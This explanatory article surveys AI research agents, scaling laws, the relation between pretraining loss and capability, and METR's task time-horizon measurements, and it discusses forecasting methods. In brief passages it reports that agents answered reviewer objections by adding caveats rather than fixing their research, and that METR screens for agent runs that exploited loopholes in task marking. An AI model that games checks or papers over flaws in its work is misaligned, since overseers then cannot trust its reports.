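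Better checking might narrow the gap. Kirgis and colleagues had the agents send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections the human experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. If AI reviewers can recognise good research more reliably than agents can produce it, developers could use the reviewers' verdicts as rewards in training, much as they already use proof checkers and software tests. Kirgis and colleagues think a reliable judge could bring quick progress.

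Nobody has shown that the AI reviewers are reliable enough. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. A reliable reviewer would also have to approve good papers. One of the outside tools wrongly recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its recommendation too much weight. Training against a reviewer like that would reward papers it rates highly, whether or not the research was sound.

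Closing the gap may also matter less for AI progress than for other research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is open-ended and how much consists of improving a known score. Agents are already good at some work of the latter kind, so they could speed up the development of new models even if they remain poor at choosing what to study.

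## Scaling laws and what they predict

Developers can estimate a language model's loss before training it by training a series of smaller models, measuring how the loss falls as size, data and compute grow, and extending the curve. Much of the case for expecting general intelligence from larger models rests on these curves. They are good evidence of a larger model's loss but much weaker evidence of what the model will be able to do.

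### The formula

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss followed a power law in model size, data and compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in one of these cuts the loss by the same percentage. Some of the trends held over a more than ten-million-fold range. The depth and width of the network had little effect on the loss within a wide range.

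Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times more compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. This advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. One reason for the difference is that Kaplan and colleagues estimated the loss of short training runs from measurements taken partway through longer ones. Training normally ends with smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, which lower the loss. The partway measurements missed this drop, so they made training on less data look less effective than it was.

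Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their results with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which can't be zero because nobody can know for certain how a text will continue. The second term is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from training it on a limited amount of text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The losses use natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits.

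| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times Chinchilla | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |

By this formula, GPT-3 was limited more by the amount of text it was trained on than by its number of parameters. An infinitely large network trained on the same data would have had a loss only 0.06 lower. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind tested the idea by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared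 with Gopher's 60.0%.

Training takes about 6ND operations, so the model in the last row requires a hundred times Chinchilla's compute. That halves the part of the loss that training can reduce, from 0.247 to 0.124, and halving it again would take roughly another hundredfold increase. Perplexity, e^L, is the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty. It falls from 6.9 to 6.1, and even a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 5.4.

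In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered much of the original data from a graph and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their own fit was E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With these constants (before rounding), the same hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.89. The new floor of 1.82 is slightly above the loss of 1.81 that the old constants give for the larger model. Two fits to much the same training runs therefore differ on the floor by as much as the whole gain from that increase.

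The uncertainty matters less for short extrapolations. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

### What an average leaves out

Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on knowing how to carry in addition, and a model's probability for the right token in those places rises from 1% to 99%. The loss on those tokens falls by 4.6, but the average falls by only 0.00046. The drop of 0.12 in the table could come from more than 250 such changes or from slightly better guesses about commas and common phrases, and the formula's prediction would be the same for both.

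In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the small models' scores. On short arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Critics and enthusiasts could both cite this result, because if abilities appear without warning, researchers can't infer from a flat score that a model type has reached its limit, or from a falling loss that the ability is on its way.

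Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, and errors are independent, a model that gets 80% of digits right gets 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of answers right. At 95% per digit it gets 60%, and at 99% it gets 90%, so steady progress on digits looks like a sudden jump in correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. When they gave GPT-3 credit for nearly correct sums, it improved gradually with size.

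Wei and colleagues had raised the same possibility, and it probably explains many of the jumps. But anyone who needs a correct total still sees a jump. This explanation is mainly useful for forecasting, because a measure that improves smoothly in small models can be extrapolated to larger ones. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on some programming problems. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate, which improved steadily with compute, rather than the share of problems solved.

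A smooth measure isn't always available in advance, though. Nanda and colleagues could track the hidden progress of their modular-addition network only because they had already worked out the rule it was learning. The GPT-4 report describes a task on which larger models had done worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the earlier scores would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

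### The argument against strong scaling

*Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse, collects objections to strong scaling, the view that larger versions of existing language models, with fairly minor additions, will be enough for AGI. The usual argument for this view, which nostalgebraist had already criticised, is that falling loss will lead to perfect prediction, and perfect prediction to general intelligence.

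Hoffmann's formula predicts that a model of any finite size will have a loss above the floor, and that each halving of this gap requires a hundred times the compute. This matters if the most important abilities lie in the last few thousandths above the floor.

Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that people are worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. A model can therefore beat people at the task it trains on and still fail at things they find easy, so human performance can't show how close to the loss floor a model has to get. This counts against the expectation that human-level intelligence will arrive with human-level loss. It also weakens the fear that useful abilities all lie close to the floor, since people reason well despite predicting text badly.

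Skalse's argument is best read as a reason to be uncertain about scaling, because it identifies an unproven step without showing that the step is false. It also concerns only models similar to those of 2022.

### Running short of text and money

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI scaling myths* (2024) that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts text, and that no comparable law predicts the appearance of new abilities. They expected models to stop getting larger when companies ran out of good data or were no longer willing to pay, and pointed out that developers were already favouring smaller models.

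Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion training tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. The cost of training grows even faster than the need for text. If one training run costs $100 million, a run that halves the reducible loss would cost about $10 billion at the same prices, and halving it again would cost about $1 trillion.

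The shrinking models are weaker evidence, because a company can keep scaling compute while its models get smaller. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Hoffmann's ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers who expect heavy use may train a small model for much longer because it costs less to run.

Improving the quality of training text can also partly make up for having less of it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better collections made training 12 times more efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. Their largest runs used nearly 60,000 times less compute than Chinchilla, and they scored the models on fairly easy questions, so the ratio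 between these gains may differ at the leading companies. The result still suggests that data will become a barrier later than a count of available tokens would indicate.

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that gains from scaling were slowing. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had championed scaling, told Reuters that the gains from larger pretraining runs had levelled off. By the time OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it had found a different way to use compute.

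### Learning to reason by trial and error

OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. The company had used reinforcement learning, or rewarded trial and error, to train it to write long chains of thought. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%.

Compute could now improve a model in two further ways, through more trial and error in training and through longer or repeated reasoning when someone used it. OpenAI's graphs showed o1's accuracy rising with both, but on a logarithmic scale, where each equal gain takes several times more compute than the last. Returns still diminished, but the new curves started at a level where extra compute cost little.

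Reinforcement learning also yields less information per token than pretraining. In pretraining, the model gets a correction at every token. But when a model writes 10,000 tokens to solve a problem and a checker marks only the final answer right or wrong, the whole attempt yields at most one bit. Reinforcement learning does let the model practise on problems for which nobody has written out the reasoning, so a shortage of human text matters less.

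### What loss doesn't record

Companies rarely publish their models' losses, so for two years outsiders could only guess how much pretraining still contributed. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released figures for 13 models, measured on company code that the models hadn't trained on. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

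oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the models that Kaplan compared. The index in the table is Anthropic's version of a general capability score that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.

| OpenAI model | Trained to reason at length | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
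| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |

These losses are lower than those from Hoffmann's formula mainly because code is more predictable than ordinary text, so the two sets aren't comparable. In the table, GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than GPT-4o and gained ten points. o3 gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also improved with nearly equal losses, scoring 130, 133 and 140.

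Loss ranked the first two models correctly. It doesn't compare models reliably when only one has learned to reason at length, because loss is measured before that stage of training. GPT-4.5, codenamed Orion, was better than GPT-4o by about as much as its lower loss would suggest, so its disappointing reception wasn't a sign that pretraining had stopped working. But a cheaper method had brought larger gains.

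### A new trend or the old one?

According to OpenAI's figures, the pretraining trend nearly stopped. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-5.2 had only slightly lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and concludes that nearly all of the company's progress between the two models came from training after pretraining and from reasoning.

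Ability still kept rising. According to Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. That date is a statistical estimate and falls some months before o1's release, so it only roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models. A forecaster who extended the loss curve would have expected OpenAI's models to stagnate, and even extending the earlier trend in ability would have underestimated later progress.

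A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) splits Epoch AI's trend by company. The speed-up of 2024 appears in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, whose pace of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025. Many people attribute the later acceleration to AI agents that help build new models. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic was instead making the same shift to large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI. If so, each company's pace may have doubled only once, and there would be less reason to expect another doubling. With so few models on each side of the break, the data can't rule out either explanation.

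Progress in pretraining then sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times faster. The pseudonymous commenter gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it fixed the problem it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. If so, the faster decline is mostly catching up and won't last.

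The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that part of the bend comes from how loss is measured, according to Don't Worry About the Vase, though the blog doubts it. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss is an average per token. If a passage that used to fill 100 tokens now fills 90, a model that predicts the passage equally well will have an 11% higher loss per token. GPT-4's loss was 0.91, so an uncorrected change of that size would raise it to 1.01 and hide a substantial improvement. It isn't clear whether OpenAI corrected for this.

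METR researchers noted on 5 December that two capability indices show no break matching the sudden fall in loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They hypothesize that models differ in how well they use long outputs. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, so a model might predict each token better without making better use of a chain of thousands of tokens.

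From 2023 to 2025, ability rose quickly while loss barely changed. In 2026, loss fell quickly, but ability kept rising at about its previous rate, so no fixed ratio between reductions in loss and gains in ability fits both periods. For a while, reinforcement learning replaced pretraining as the main source of OpenAI's progress, and the two now work together. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) writes that pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software lets it apply what it knows.

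Compute is also a poor guide to this progress. Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study with Kaplan and is now at Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than 170 times Chinchilla's total. Using Hoffmann's constants, an increase of that size would lower the loss by little more than the last row of the first table shows. Most of the improvement from Chinchilla to these models must therefore come from better data, better methods and reinforcement learning.

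### Should loss be the yardstick?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most methods in AI merely harness an intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. Compression and prediction are equivalent, because a token that a model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to store. GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99 on OpenAI's code, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 would compress the same code into 23% less space. OpenAI published its figures to support Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits, based partly on this measure, that they won't cross until they can monitor AI systems better.

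Loss has an advantage over benchmarks for this purpose because it can keep falling until it reaches a floor, whereas benchmarks stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objects to using it as a limit because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and because developers can shift the number by changing the training recipe or the test's format. Kaplan also objects that a cap would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

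Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of such a shift. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite because it gives probability zero to every token containing a Z, and −log 0 is infinite. They think auditors would catch such a crude trick but might miss subtler ones. They still support the proposal as one part of a wider scheme, but warn that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

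Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems, including that the floor on loss, the constant E in Hoffmann's formula, is unknown. Two fits to much the same data disagreed on its value. Pachocki nevertheless links abilities to particular losses. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI associates groundbreaking results in mathematics with a loss of about 0.76 and expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

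The mathematical link was observed after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk whom Don't Worry About the Vase quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for 0.70 was made in advance. At the pace of 2026, a model could go from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the earlier pace. But "transformative" could describe many things, so the forecast will test the yardstick only if somebody first specifies the tasks.

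## The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run AI agents on the same tasks, and estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. They call this length the agent's 50% time horizon. It has grown from seconds to days since 2019, and many forecasts of AI progress extrapolate this trend.

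### How METR measures a time horizon

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The shortest take a few seconds and the longest about 30 hours. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR hires professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks, and each task usually gets about four attempts. In the original study, METR paid them extra for speed or success. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or reached the eight-hour limit, according to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the 2025 paper that introduced the method. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours. When too few people succeed,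 METR uses an expert's estimate or the time the task took during quality checks.

METR then runs each model as an agent, with six attempts at every task. Staff check for runs in which the model exploited a loophole in the marking. Finally, they fit a curve to each model's results. A formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) implies that the probability of success is

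*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). These figures make β about 0.81. The same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 30 seconds, but METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them properly would take many more very short tasks.

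Even the 80% figures call for some caution. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) acknowledges that getting better at very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, because it flattens the curve. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss argues that the published 80% horizons are off by about a factor of ten.

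A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from METR's testers, who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be. Someone who already knew the program might fix the same fault much sooner.

### From two seconds to a working week

The table uses the estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) for the models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-2's figure comes from the original study. The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and the one for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

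| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
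| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week | |

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it gave a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023. The next major update was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November. Faisal gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

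These numbers cover different periods and different tasks, so they don't show a steady acceleration. For the whole period since 2019, METR's January data still gave a doubling time of 196 days. METR had also enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks shortened it by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raising GPT-5's by 55%. Growth has been faster in recent years, but how much faster depends on the starting date and the choice of tasks.

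A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from early 2026, had already put growth at that rate, up from about threefold per year before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of companies' compute spending. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

### Nine months of growth

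A horizon that starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *d* months reaches *h*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*) after *m* months. METR added Opus 4.6 to its graph on 20 February 2026 and published its November update exactly nine months later. Starting from 12 hours, the three doubling times give these predictions:

| Doubling time | Growth in nine months | Predicted horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.4 times | 29 hours |
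| 4.3 months | 4.3 times | 51 hours |
| 3.6 months | 5.7 times | 68 hours |

If a working week is 40 hours, the reported horizon for GPT-6 Astra falls between the first two predictions. Growth from 12 to 40 hours in nine months means a doubling time of 5.2 months, or 4.0 months if only seven months separated the two models' releases. The reported horizon also exceeds the 24 hours that Ajeya Cotra forecast in January for the end of 2026. That forecast already seemed much too conservative by the time of *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*.

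METR estimated the 3.6-month doubling time after the newer models had come out, so the 68-hour figure isn't a real prediction. It overshoots, perhaps because "about a working week" is a loose description, or because the November tasks differ from those used to measure Opus 4.6 at 12 hours.

The starting point is uncertain as well. METR first estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, then corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March. The top of the interval for Opus 4.5 is more than four times the bottom. If the interval for Opus 4.6 is proportionally as wide, its true horizon could be from 6 to 27 hours, and the prediction at 4.3 months per doubling would range from 27 to 117 hours. That range is wider than the spread between the predictions from the three doubling times, so we couldn't tell from a result of 40 hours which doubling time is right.

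### Too few long tasks

The intervals are wide mainly because METR had few tasks hard enough. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those; the other times are estimates. The original study also had an eight-hour limit, so nobody could record a longer time.

By 2026 the best models could do almost every task in the set. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR estimates a model's horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures at each task length, so if a model fails only a handful of tasks, those few largely determine the estimate. METR had called for new tasks in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) because most of those behind the original graph took people eight hours or less.

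The shortage of tasks was a problem even at shorter lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by a writer called shash42, pointed out that the set then had only six tasks between two and four hours long, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could have raised its model's horizon by training on such contests. The post shows how much one narrow skill could affect a supposedly general measure, but not that any company trained its model this way.

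The shape of the trend is uncertain too. Moss found that four reasonable growth curves fitted METR's data equally well but gave very different forecasts. METR prefers a steady exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that shoots up to infinity. METR rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it sees no sign of a slowdown in the data. It adds that an S-curve looks exponential early on, so tiny differences in the data would give wildly different ceilings. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the graph, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

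### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and reanalysed the results of 26 models on METR's 228 tasks. The simpler of their two statistical models is

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β*f*(log₂ *t*),

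where α is a language model's ability and *f* converts human time into difficulty. METR's approach makes *f* a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let the data choose its shape, provided that longer tasks never counted as easier.

They found that *f* is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A task that takes a person half an hour is therefore not much harder for AI than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. On tasks not used in the fitting, the new curves predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

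This mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. The estimates for the strongest models barely change, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score, α, for each model, which doesn't have to be expressed in hours. After rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. So the graph may be a good record of general software ability even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

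The labels matter more when someone extends the line to tasks that take a month. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same pattern. If difficulty stops rising with length beyond a week, a small improvement could take the horizon from a week to several months. If difficulty rises more steeply, the horizon could stall even as models improve. Extending the line therefore requires predicting both how hard month-long tasks are for AI and how fast AI will improve.

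### Errors in the human times

METR treats the human completion time for each task as exact, though it may be the average of only two or three successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis allowing for errors in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

The horizons were less certain. Including the uncertainty in human times widened their intervals by 14%. If METR's testers were consistently fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts made the horizons 28% to 47% longer, because the average then included people who would have needed more time. METR expects its horizons to be too long relative to experts who already know the project, since those experts would finish sooner than its testers.

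Such errors don't change the doubling time. If every human time is too short by half, so is every horizon, and the line on the graph moves down without changing its slope. The errors also have little effect on forecasts, because at 4.3 months per doubling, an error by a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which a model reaches a given horizon by only about five months.

An error that changes with task length would affect the slope. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, but couldn't test this without more data. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, which understates recent models' horizons more than older models'. The true growth would then be faster than METR reports.

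### A constant failure rate

In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the way success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its probability of success is then

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*),

just as a radioactive sample has a half-life. This is the compounding formula that LeCun used against language models, with minutes in place of tokens.

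On this view, an agent's horizon at one success rate determines its horizon at every other rate. The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. The table compares this rule with METR's curve for GPT-5, using the original estimates of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

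| Human time | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours 34 minutes | 25% | 36% |
| 9 hours 8 minutes | 6% | 24% |

METR's curve gives GPT-5 more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones than a constant failure rate would. The two curves still ranked models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size when *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied them to results on a set of mathematical programming problems. The paper also notes that METR's curve is a convenient summary and doesn't explain why models fail.

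Ord's rule offers an explanation, but repeated runs show that random slips can't be the whole explanation. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on every run of a two-hour task, all six runs would agree only 3% of the time. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours and always failed at another third. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern more widely. When a model attempted a task several times, the results were unanimous in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if the runs were independent.

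A constant failure rate could still be roughly right if each hour of work has the same chance of including an obstacle that a particular model can't get past. Longer tasks would then fail more often, but retrying them would rarely help. Completing them would usually require a better model or human help at the difficult step.

Both curves imply that anyone who needs reliability will have to wait longer, though not indefinitely if the trend continues. With a constant failure rate and a doubling time of 4.3 months, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about 26 months after the 50% horizon does. With METR's curve and GPT-5's value of β, the delay is about 35 months.

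### Without written working

An agent with a horizon of several days writes out a great deal of reasoning as it works. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how the model does without this written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). Based on 37 benchmarks, it puts the model's 50% horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar figure, 30 minutes, using mathematics alone.

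The same researchers had extrapolated from data up to April 2026 that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra probably reached that level years early. The estimate of its horizon is rough because the model scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, leaving few failures to fit a curve to.

The model improved greatly on tasks that require several steps in sequence, such as looking up one item to find out where to look for the next. The proofs about a transformer's fixed depth still hold, but the limit they establish evidently doesn't rule out many problems that take people half an hour. The time a person takes is a poor measure of how many steps must happen in order, since they may spend most of that half hour reading or trying out ideas that a network can consider in parallel.

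### Tasks that no program can mark

METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking, which also suit reinforcement learning. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, agents' scores fell substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of only running tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports a similar gap on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. Project maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

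For its November update, METR added tasks that require judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

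Even so, models have improved at designing tests. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The bar is evidently lower than what METR's staff would want to use. An improvement of one step on a rough scale in a year isn't enough to calculate a doubling time.

Records of ordinary work also show much shorter horizons than METR's graph. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal AI use. Naam's figures imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores for the same models were 33 and 41 times longer. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's graph suggest.

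The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's capability index into METR horizons to get his benchmark figures, rather than testing the models directly. The 80% threshold is also hard to apply to real work, because some tasks may be impossible as described. If more than one request in five can't be completed, no agent can reach 80% at any task length. METR removes faulty tasks from its set, but an employee may not know that a request is faulty until an agent has tried it.

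OpenAI's figures at lower success rates show faster growth. In March, its agents succeeded 23% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, and in October they succeeded 35% of the time on tasks of four to eight hours. If longer tasks are harder, the task length at which they succeed 23% of the time must have at least roughly doubled in those seven months. That is at least close to METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months, though the mix of tasks may have changed.

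In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on Epoch's capability index. A high score on checkable tasks evidently doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

METR found similar exponential growth in several other fields, at very different levels, but this doesn't justify drawing a line for judgement tasks that is lower than METR's with the same slope. A time horizon only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Judging an argument may take an expert five minutes and still be harder for a model than a day of programming. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which human time was a poor guide to AI success, one by METR on understanding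 videos and another on a broad range of economically useful work.

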